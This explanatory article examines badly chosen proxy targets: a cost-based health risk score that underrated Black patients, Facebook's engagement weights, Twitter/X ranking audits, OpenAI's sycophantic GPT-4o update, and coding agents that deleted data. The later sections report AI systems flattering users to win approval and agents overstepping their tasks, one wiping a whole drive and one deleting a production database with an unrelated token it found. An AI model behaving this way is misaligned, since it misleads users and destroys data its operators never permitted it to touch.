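High-risk care management programmes offer patients with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so a health system has to choose whom to enrol. Ideally it would pick the patients who would benefit most, but nobody can observe that benefit in advance. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), developers got around this by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most and would also have the greatest costs. Insurers already record costs, so the task became an ordinary prediction problem.

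*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest products of this type. The product was Impact Pro, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, sells it to hospitals. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

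The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict total medical spending for the following year. It does not use race. Its label, the machine learning term for the quantity a model learns to predict, is cost.

### Sicker at the same score

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital to study its primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 who were covered by risk-based contracts, which make the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care. The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, label, and scores, as well as the patients' later bills and medical records, while outsiders who study a commercial algorithm usually have to guess how it works.

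The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selected patients for its programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Judging by earlier medical studies, the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30 percent difference in mortality.

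To estimate how many places in the programme this affected, the researchers simulated selection without the gap. They compared a white patient above the cutoff with a Black patient below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

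Counting the highest scorers by race would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of that group and about 12 percent of the sample, and their average score was slightly higher than that of white patients. But they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, and the score reflected only part of that difference.

### Two patients with four conditions each

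Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer surgical admissions and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why from their data. Earlier research suggests several causes, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

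A simplified version of the score shows what such a gap does. Suppose that a formula predicts next year's spending as

$1,000 + $1,000 × (number of chronic conditions) + 0.6 × (last year's spending)

and the programme takes everyone with a prediction of at least $12,000. Patients A and B have the same four conditions. Patient A sees specialists regularly, while patient B can't easily leave work and skips some appointments.

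| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Last year's spending | $12,000 | $10,200 |
| Predicted spending | $12,200 | $11,120 |
| Enrolled? | Yes | No |
| Prediction with a fifth condition and the same past spending | $13,200 | $12,120 |

Patient A, who has four conditions, gets a place, but Patient B would need five conditions to get one. If B keeps skipping appointments, B's spending will probably be low again next year, and so will B's next score.

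The ranking goes wrong because the gap between cost and need is larger for some patients than for others. If everyone's bills fell short of their needs by the same amount, ranking patients by cost would give the same order as ranking them by need. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between a label and what it stands for, where the mismatch differs between groups.

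### Accurate predictions of cost

Suppose that A and B go on to cost exactly what the formula predicted. Anyone who checks the predictions against the bills will find no error at all. The real score came close to this. A score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if people with the same score have the same average outcome:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs the following year. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Among the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. These differences are only 3 or 4 percent, whereas Black patients at the enrolment cutoff had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. Because Black patients had lower bills for the same illnesses, a score that predicted cost accurately for both groups had to underestimate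 how sick Black patients were.

Testing against cost was normal in the industry. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check. The football tracker in the first section had a similar limitation, since it could compute its error only against the object it was following.

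*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives another medical example, a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Such a model can be well calibrated for diagnoses and still underestimate how many people have the disease, because some have never been diagnosed. When the researchers also counted people whose blood tests showed diabetes, the model's risk scores were too low for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model used race as an input.

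### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in what they were trained to predict: total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

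| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. This group accounted for less of total spending than the group selected using cost, but for almost as much avoidable spending, which a care programme has some chance of reducing.

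Even the best of these models fell well short of the 46.5 percent in the simulation. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model has to predict, and it only replaced white patients with Black patients, never the reverse. The 26.7 percent is therefore a better guide to what a hospital could have achieved by changing the label.

The study covered one algorithm at one hospital, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). But the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process.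 The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

### What the doctors corrected

The hospital used both the score and doctors' judgement to select patients. Those above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. For anyone above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave the patient's primary care doctor information from medical records and claims, and asked whether the patient would benefit. Doctors know things about their patients that do not appear in bills, so their review could have corrected the score's errors.

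It corrected very few of them. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. A simulation that filled the same number of places at each level of the score with randomly chosen patients gave 18.3 percent. If the hospital had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level, the figure would have been 26.9 percent. The actual choices therefore closed about a tenth of the gap between random selection and selection by predicted health. Even that small improvement may be due to chance, because the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent was not statistically significant.

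The doctors did not seem to be finding sicker patients of any race, either. The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3 percent of all active chronic conditions. In simulations, choosing patients at random at each score would have captured 3.4 percent, and choosing them by predicted health would have captured 6.4 percent. Some of this shortfall may come from administrative rules that the simulations ignored, since enrolment also depended on a patient's clinic and insurance history, and on whether they lived in a nursing home.

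The doctors also had little reason to suspect the score. *AI health literacy* suggests they may not have known that a low score could reflect too little past treatment. They probably had less chance to notice unmet needs in patients who came in less often, and Black patients, though sicker, averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year compared with 4.9 for white patients. Nobody prompted doctors about patients who scored below the 55th percentile.

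### Optum's reply and the case for predicting cost

On 25 October 2019, the day after the study came out online, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth and told it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had found the cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

Optum called the researchers' conclusions "misleading", as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. It said that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of each patient. The model was indeed only one source of information, but this does not answer the criticism, because the study never disputed the accuracy of the cost predictions. Combining the score with doctors' knowledge is sensible,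 but the enrolment figures suggest that their knowledge changed very little at this hospital.

Predicting cost is still reasonable for some purposes, such as forecasting an insurer's bills for next year. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers explicitly want to find expensive patients in order to reduce total spending, and recommends predicting a different outcome, such as the number of chronic diseases, when need matters most. Hospitals ran the care programmes partly to save money and partly to help the patients with the greatest need.

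Total cost is a poor label even when the goal is to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the programmes save money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that lead to very expensive treatment, while they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants savings should therefore predict avoidable costs. In the retraining experiment, using that label instead of total cost also raised the share of Black patients from 14.1 to 21.0 percent.

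A count of chronic conditions can also understate need, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. It also keeps the developers' first assumption, that the sickest patients are the ones a nurse's phone calls will help most. That isn't necessarily true, and no label based on health alone can identify the patients who would benefit most.

### Later work on choosing labels

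Hospitals often have no better label. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisited the data from this case and found that leaving out some inputs can make a score fairer and more accurate about the real target in such cases. In the example of A and B, a formula without last year's spending would predict their bills less accurately, but it would give them the same score, as their needs warrant.

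Other researchers have tried to catch a bad label earlier. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes a question on whether the predicted quantity is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a statistical method on the same three labels as the retraining experiment, and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased label. This helps hospitals with small datasets, but the method can only compare labels that someone has already proposed and collected.

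Milliman (2020), a company that sells competing scores, applied the Obermeyer study's definition of bias to two of its own models for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. It found no sign of racial bias in the models, which relied on diagnoses. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it did test the scores against health.

### US rules in 2025 and 2026

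Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule, effective 1 May 2025, applied this to tools that support patient care decisions (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, 2025). The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

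The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, but the fault in the cost score was in its label. The score used age and sex, so a hospital would probably have had to include it in such a review. But a reviewer who looked only for race among the inputs would have found nothing. A similar score without age or sex could fall outside the duty, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

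In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) narrowed another protection, this one under Title VI, a civil rights law for federally funded programmes. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers the change. A disparate-impact test checks for unequal effects, whether or not anyone intended them. The cost score would have failed such a test because it disadvantaged Black patients even though it left out race.

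From January 2025, separate federal rules required certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 pieces of information about it, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. These included the tool's intended use, training data, validation, performance and known risks. California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the requirement to a nutrition label. A hospital could have learned from such a label that Impact Pro's developers had tested it against cost. The label would also have listed good results on that test, so the hospital would still have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

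HHS proposed dropping the disclosures at the end of December 2025. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the department cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) objected that the change would weaken oversight just as hospitals were adopting more AI. The department finalised the rule on 26 October 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the expected savings from the whole package at $1.55 billion. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, in late December 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

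## Feeds and a chatbot that pursued approval signals: Facebook, X and GPT-4o

The hospital score predicted cost because insurers already recorded costs. Social networks and chatbot companies record what people click, comment on and approve, and use this as a proxy for what people value. The proxy is reasonable because people often respond to things they like, but they also respond to posts that make them angry and approve of answers that flatter them.

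### Scoring a post by its predicted reactions

A social network has far more posts than anyone can read. Its recommender, the software that fills each user's feed, removes clearly illegal posts, selects a set of candidates and then ranks them. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains, the platforms earn money from advertising and want to keep users entertained, but that goal is too broad to settle which post a user should see next. The recommender therefore predicts engagement, meaning specific reactions such as likes, comments and shares. In a simple version, each post gets the score

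score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each p is the probability that this user will react in a certain way, and each w is the number of points the company gives that reaction.

Suppose a recommender has to rank a friend's holiday photo and an argument about immigration. The weights below are ones Facebook used in early 2018, and the probabilities are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Photo | Argument |
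|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| "Love" emoji | 5 | 4% | 0% |
| "Angry" emoji | 5 | 0% | 10% |
| Long comment | 30 | 1% | 2% |
| Score | | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Score if "angry" counts for 0 | | 0.90 | 0.65 |

With the angry emoji weighted at 5, the argument ranks above the photo. If the engineers cut that weight to 0, the photo ranks first. The predictions stay the same and may be perfectly accurate, so, as with the hospital score, checking them against what users later do would not reveal a badly chosen weight.

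### What Facebook wanted from the 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Most of what outsiders know about the change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a way to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

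The company had another reason, which it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook therefore used one metric to pursue both better conversations and more activity.

Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff built the first version in just over a month. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five tokens (roughly, words), so a five-word insult could earn as much as a five-word condolence. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

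To choose these weights, the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who responded than about the kind of response, and many cared little about having their posts reshared. But Facebook also drew on experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting. The researcher Jenna Burrell pointed out to Metz that the document does not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

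### Five points for anger

The extra weight on emoji reactions dated from 2017, before the MSI change. Choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than clicking "like", so Facebook assumed that the post had made a stronger impression. Even if it had, the user might not want more posts of the same kind. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) recounts that Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, but those clicks counted towards showing them more of it.

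Nieman Lab (2021) describes a screenshot in which one employee, anticipating the problem, asked whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the emphasis on anger in coverage of the documents, because Facebook had given all the new emojis the same weight. The number of clicks partly supports this objection. In 2020 users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, which at five points each would be 55 billion points for love and about 2 billion for anger. However, a recommender ranks individual posts, and Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry clicks were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

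### Warnings from inside Facebook

By the company's usual measures, the 2018 change worked. Tests that August showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. (Accounts of the documents disagree about its effect on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that people spent less time on the platform, but a 2019 note quoted by Metz lists more time viewing the feed among the benefits.) Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

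In November 2018 an internal researcher reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments. The following April, two researchers passed on complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative.

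The party's estimate is weak evidence on its own, since politicians have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. But it fits the click data and suggests a kind of harm that the earlier cases lacked. The linesman in Inverness did nothing to attract the camera, whereas publishers and parties could learn what the recommender rewarded and produce more of it.

### Fixes accepted and refused

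Employees proposed many changes over the next two years. Merrill and Oremus and Hagey and Horwitz describe what happened to the main ones.

| Date | Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cut all emoji reactions from 5 points to 4 | Adopted |
| April 2019 | Demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions | Adopted, with unknown effect |
| Late 2019 | Give different emojis different weights worldwide | Refused |
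| Spring 2020 | For civic and health posts, reduce the boost for content likely to spread through long chains of reshares | Adopted |
| April 2020 | Extend that reduction to other posts | Refused as a broad change |
| 2020 | Cut all emoji reactions to 1.5 points | Adopted |
| September 2020 | Cut "angry" to 0 and raise "love" and "sad" to 2 | Adopted |

The most revealing refusal came in April 2020, when Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such problems, presented the wider change to Zuckerberg. Early tests had found that weakening the reshare boost reduced the spread of false content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Her team was arguing that MSI rewarded the wrong posts, so a drop in MSI might have meant that the fix was working, but under Zuckerberg's condition a material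 drop would have prevented the launch.

One of Facebook's safeguards also depended on the faulty score. When software classified a post as harmful, Facebook could halve its score, which was usually enough to push it far down the feed. A typical post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A few reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

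After Facebook set the angry emoji's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. For this weight, at least, the company could improve the feed without losing engagement. It could have learned that a year earlier by trying the proposal it refused. Metz reports that staff chose zero over 0.5 after asking the communications department which number would be easier to defend publicly.

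Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media, and that a ranking change did not cause the world's divisions. This is true, but Facebook's researchers had claimed only that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit this. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive topics the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

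### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the posts Twitter's recommender chose with the posts people wanted, a comparison missing from Facebook's documents. In February 2023, before Twitter became X later that year, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one's tone, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

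The engagement ranking showed tweets that were angrier than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24. Participants felt worse about that side after reading them. Overall, they wanted the ranking's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement was a weak but usable proxy for most content. For politics it did worse than recency, as participants wanted the ranking's political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests would not have revealed the problem, because people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking.

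Replies may explain part of this. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024, comparing the values users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values correlated at 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with what X's ranking promoted from among those posts.

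Users' likes mostly went to posts that matched their values. Their replies matched much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that ran against their values. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who replies to a post to say it is wrong may therefore be shown more posts like it. This is still a hypothesis, since Epstein and colleagues did not change anyone's feed to test it, and their data on users' own engagement came from only 149 people. The mismatch was also much smaller for Republicans and disappeared for them in a repeat of the study.

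### The trouble with asking people

An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. Economists have traditionally been wary of this because what people say often doesn't predict what they do, and survey respondents may give the answers they think are expected. Participants in the Twitter study also rated about twenty tweets in a row, which could have made them careless, although Milli and colleagues excluded anyone who failed attention checks.

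Even sincere answers can produce a one-sided feed. When the researchers selected the ten tweets each person most wanted from a pool of roughly twenty, the feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But almost all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People apparently objected to hostility mainly when it targeted their own side. Because the pool was so small and half of it was picked for engagement, the experiment can't show whether users would have welcomed civil posts from opponents.

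When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the selection became much less hostile and no more one-sided than Twitter's. That rule adds a judgement users had not asked for, about what is good for public debate. A company that adopts the rule has to defend that judgement openly, whereas a company that ranks by engagement can say it is giving people what they choose.

Platforms can also combine surveys with engagement. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta, Facebook's parent company, does this for short videos. Meta asks some users to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale of one to five, and trains a model to predict the ratings. Its previous rules for detecting interest had a precision of 48.3 percent, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new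 user survey model*, so more than half of the videos they identified as matching a user's interests did not. Meta reports that the new model improved satisfaction and engagement.

### Changing the order of posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a different ranking would change anything for users, which surveys and correlations leave open. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, the experiment used a browser extension to alter the X feeds of 1,256 people. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. After three days with a normal feed, one group had the flagged posts moved down in their feeds for a week, while another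 group saw more of them. Each group had its own control group.

The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports effects on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the other party. People who saw fewer of the posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both effects are small, and the first could be close to zero, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06.

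The researchers found no significant change in likes, reshares or time spent on X, just as Facebook had found no significant change when it stopped counting angry reactions. However, the group shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2 percent of posts, compared with 5.0 percent in its control group. A larger experiment might show that this drop is real, which would matter to a company that depends on engagement.

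### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

A recommender can only choose among posts that people have written, whereas training a chatbot on approval changes what it writes. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

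OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had good reason to use this data, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

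OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each reward signal, but invented ones show how an extra signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on expected approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If approval makes up 40 percent of the total, training favours the flattering answer, which scores 0.72 to the honest answer's 0.68.

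OpenAI believes that something similar happened, and that the update as a whole weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, though it called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a likely cause, but probably not the only one.

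### Good test results and a vague warning

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like the new model.

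This trial could not provide an independent check, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up data to help train the model and then to help judge it. A more flattering model would tend to do well in training and in the trial, much as the same dust confused both of Rosetta's star trackers. Users also usually rate an answer before they can know whether the advice was good. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

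The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before release. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. The company had to weigh a few testers' impressions against the update's good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

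The testers' warning was much vaguer than the one at Facebook, where an employee had predicted the actual problem. OpenAI could still have investigated it before deciding whether to release the model. For example, testers could have asked the model the same question twice, claiming to hold one opinion the first time and the opposite opinion the second, and checked whether it agreed with both. A company that cancelled every release over a bad feeling would lose some good ones, but a delay of a few days would have done little harm compared with releasing a faulty model to a service that 500 million people used each week.

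### The rollback

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because the old model was still available, OpenAI could switch back before it fully understood what had gone wrong. Facebook, by contrast, took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions, partly because its managers kept weighing each fix against engagement.

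OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. These changes address the main failures in April, particularly the lack of a sycophancy test. But neither of the company's accounts includes a sycophancy score for the withdrawn model or its replacement, so they provide no baseline for judging whether later versions flatter people less.

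## Coding agents that deleted the wrong data: Antigravity and PocketOS

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update in about a day because it had kept the old model, but deleted files can be harder to recover. In November 2025, a coding agent (an AI agent that writes software and runs commands) erased a photographer's whole drive after he asked it to clear a cache. He never recovered most of his media files. In April 2026, another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company, which learned about two days later that its data had survived.

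### A cache folder and a whole drive

The photographer, known as Tassos M, was building a small program to rate his photos and sort them into folders. He used Google's Antigravity, a programming tool in which an agent plans the work, writes the code and runs commands on the user's computer. According to Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*, he had to clear the cache before restarting the program's server. A cache holds temporary files that the software can rebuild, so deleting one is normally harmless. He asked the agent to clear the cache.

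AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) dates the incident to 27 November 2025 and gives the command that the agent reportedly ran:

`rmdir /s /q d:\`

On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the usual confirmation prompt. The path at the end of the command specifies what to remove. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025) reports that the intended target was a folder inside the project, such as one named .vite. Suppose the project was in a folder called photo-app.

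| Path in the command | What Windows removes |
|---|---|
| `d:\photo-app\.vite` | The cache |
| `d:\photo-app` | The whole project |
| `d:\` | Everything on the drive |

A file path lists locations from the outermost to the innermost, so a path that loses its end is still valid but refers to a larger folder or the whole drive. Windows therefore had no error to report. The command deleted the cache along with everything else, so a check that the cache was gone would have passed. Comparing the path with the project folder before running the command would have exposed the mistake, because `d:\` is not inside `d:\photo-app`.

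### Turbo mode

Agentpedia, a guide for users, describes three settings that controlled when the agent could run a command. "Off" required the user's approval. "Auto", the default, let a classifier pick out safe commands but still asked before deleting a folder and all its contents. "Turbo" ran every command except those on a forbidden list. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that Turbo was on, and the user blamed it in the title of their own video. How-To Geek is more cautious, but mentions a commenter who could reproduce the problem only in Turbo.

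If Turbo was on, Antigravity did not ask him to confirm the command, and because of `/q`, neither did Windows. A prompt might have saved the drive, since the command was short and ended in the name of a whole drive, but people who approve many commands can miss a bad one. He presumably chose Turbo himself, but he was a casual developer, and he said that nothing during setup suggested keeping the agent away from the rest of his computer and that the tool never asked him for access to the whole drive.

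This account rests on his Reddit post, his text logs, an 11-minute video and explanations the agent wrote afterwards. The logs and video are reasonable evidence of what the agent deleted, but weaker evidence of why. In one message the agent wrote that it had "incorrectly targeted the root of your D: drive". In another, which Fudzilla quotes, it wrote that the command "was critically mishandled by the system". According to the first explanation, the agent wrote the wrong path, while the second suggests that it wrote a correct path and other software mishandled it. How-To Geek blames a path parsing error, but that explanation comes from the agent's review of its own logs, so it does not settle the question. Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating.

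The agent also wrote, incorrectly, that the files had bypassed the Recycle Bin because of `/q`, and How-To Geek repeated the error. `rmdir` never uses the Recycle Bin, and `/q` only suppresses the confirmation prompt.

Google now ties each Antigravity agent to a project with its own list of folders. Users can review every command and file access, and limit which paths the agent may use. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, a guide to the command-line version, shows settings with access outside the workspace switched off. These limits would probably have stopped the command, but users can remove them. A reply in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a thread on Google's developer forum, explains how to give the agent full access and let every command proceed. Another forum post, *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), makes the unverified claim that an Antigravity agent wiped a C: drive on 21 July 2026.

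### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The company kept its database on a volume, a kind of rented disk, at the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS tested changes in a staging environment, which was supposed to be separate from the production environment that its customers used.

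According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this, it used an API token, a string of characters that gives software access to a service, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task. It sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's system deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

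The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he called 23 April the day before it. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* also gives the date as 24 April, but Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, treats the day of Crane's post as the day of the incident.

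In the Antigravity case, the user asked for a deletion and the agent applied it to the wrong path. The PocketOS agent went wrong earlier, because deleting any volume was outside its task. The credential mismatch was a good point to hand the problem to a human. Reporting it and waiting would have delayed Crane by a few minutes.

### A token for web addresses

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. He writes that Railway did not warn him that it could also delete volumes, and that he would not have stored it if he had known.

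In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to everything in the customer's account, but says that a token with the right scope existed and that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Crane says that Railway had no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Railway's *Public API* describes the types of token that customers can create, and comparing these with the task shows that both accounts are partly right.

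| Token | Access | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account (the one the agent found) | Everything in the account | Yes |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if the volume was in that workspace |
| Project, for production | One environment | Probably |
| Project, for staging | One environment | Probably not |
| Domain changes only | Web addresses | No, but Railway did not offer one |

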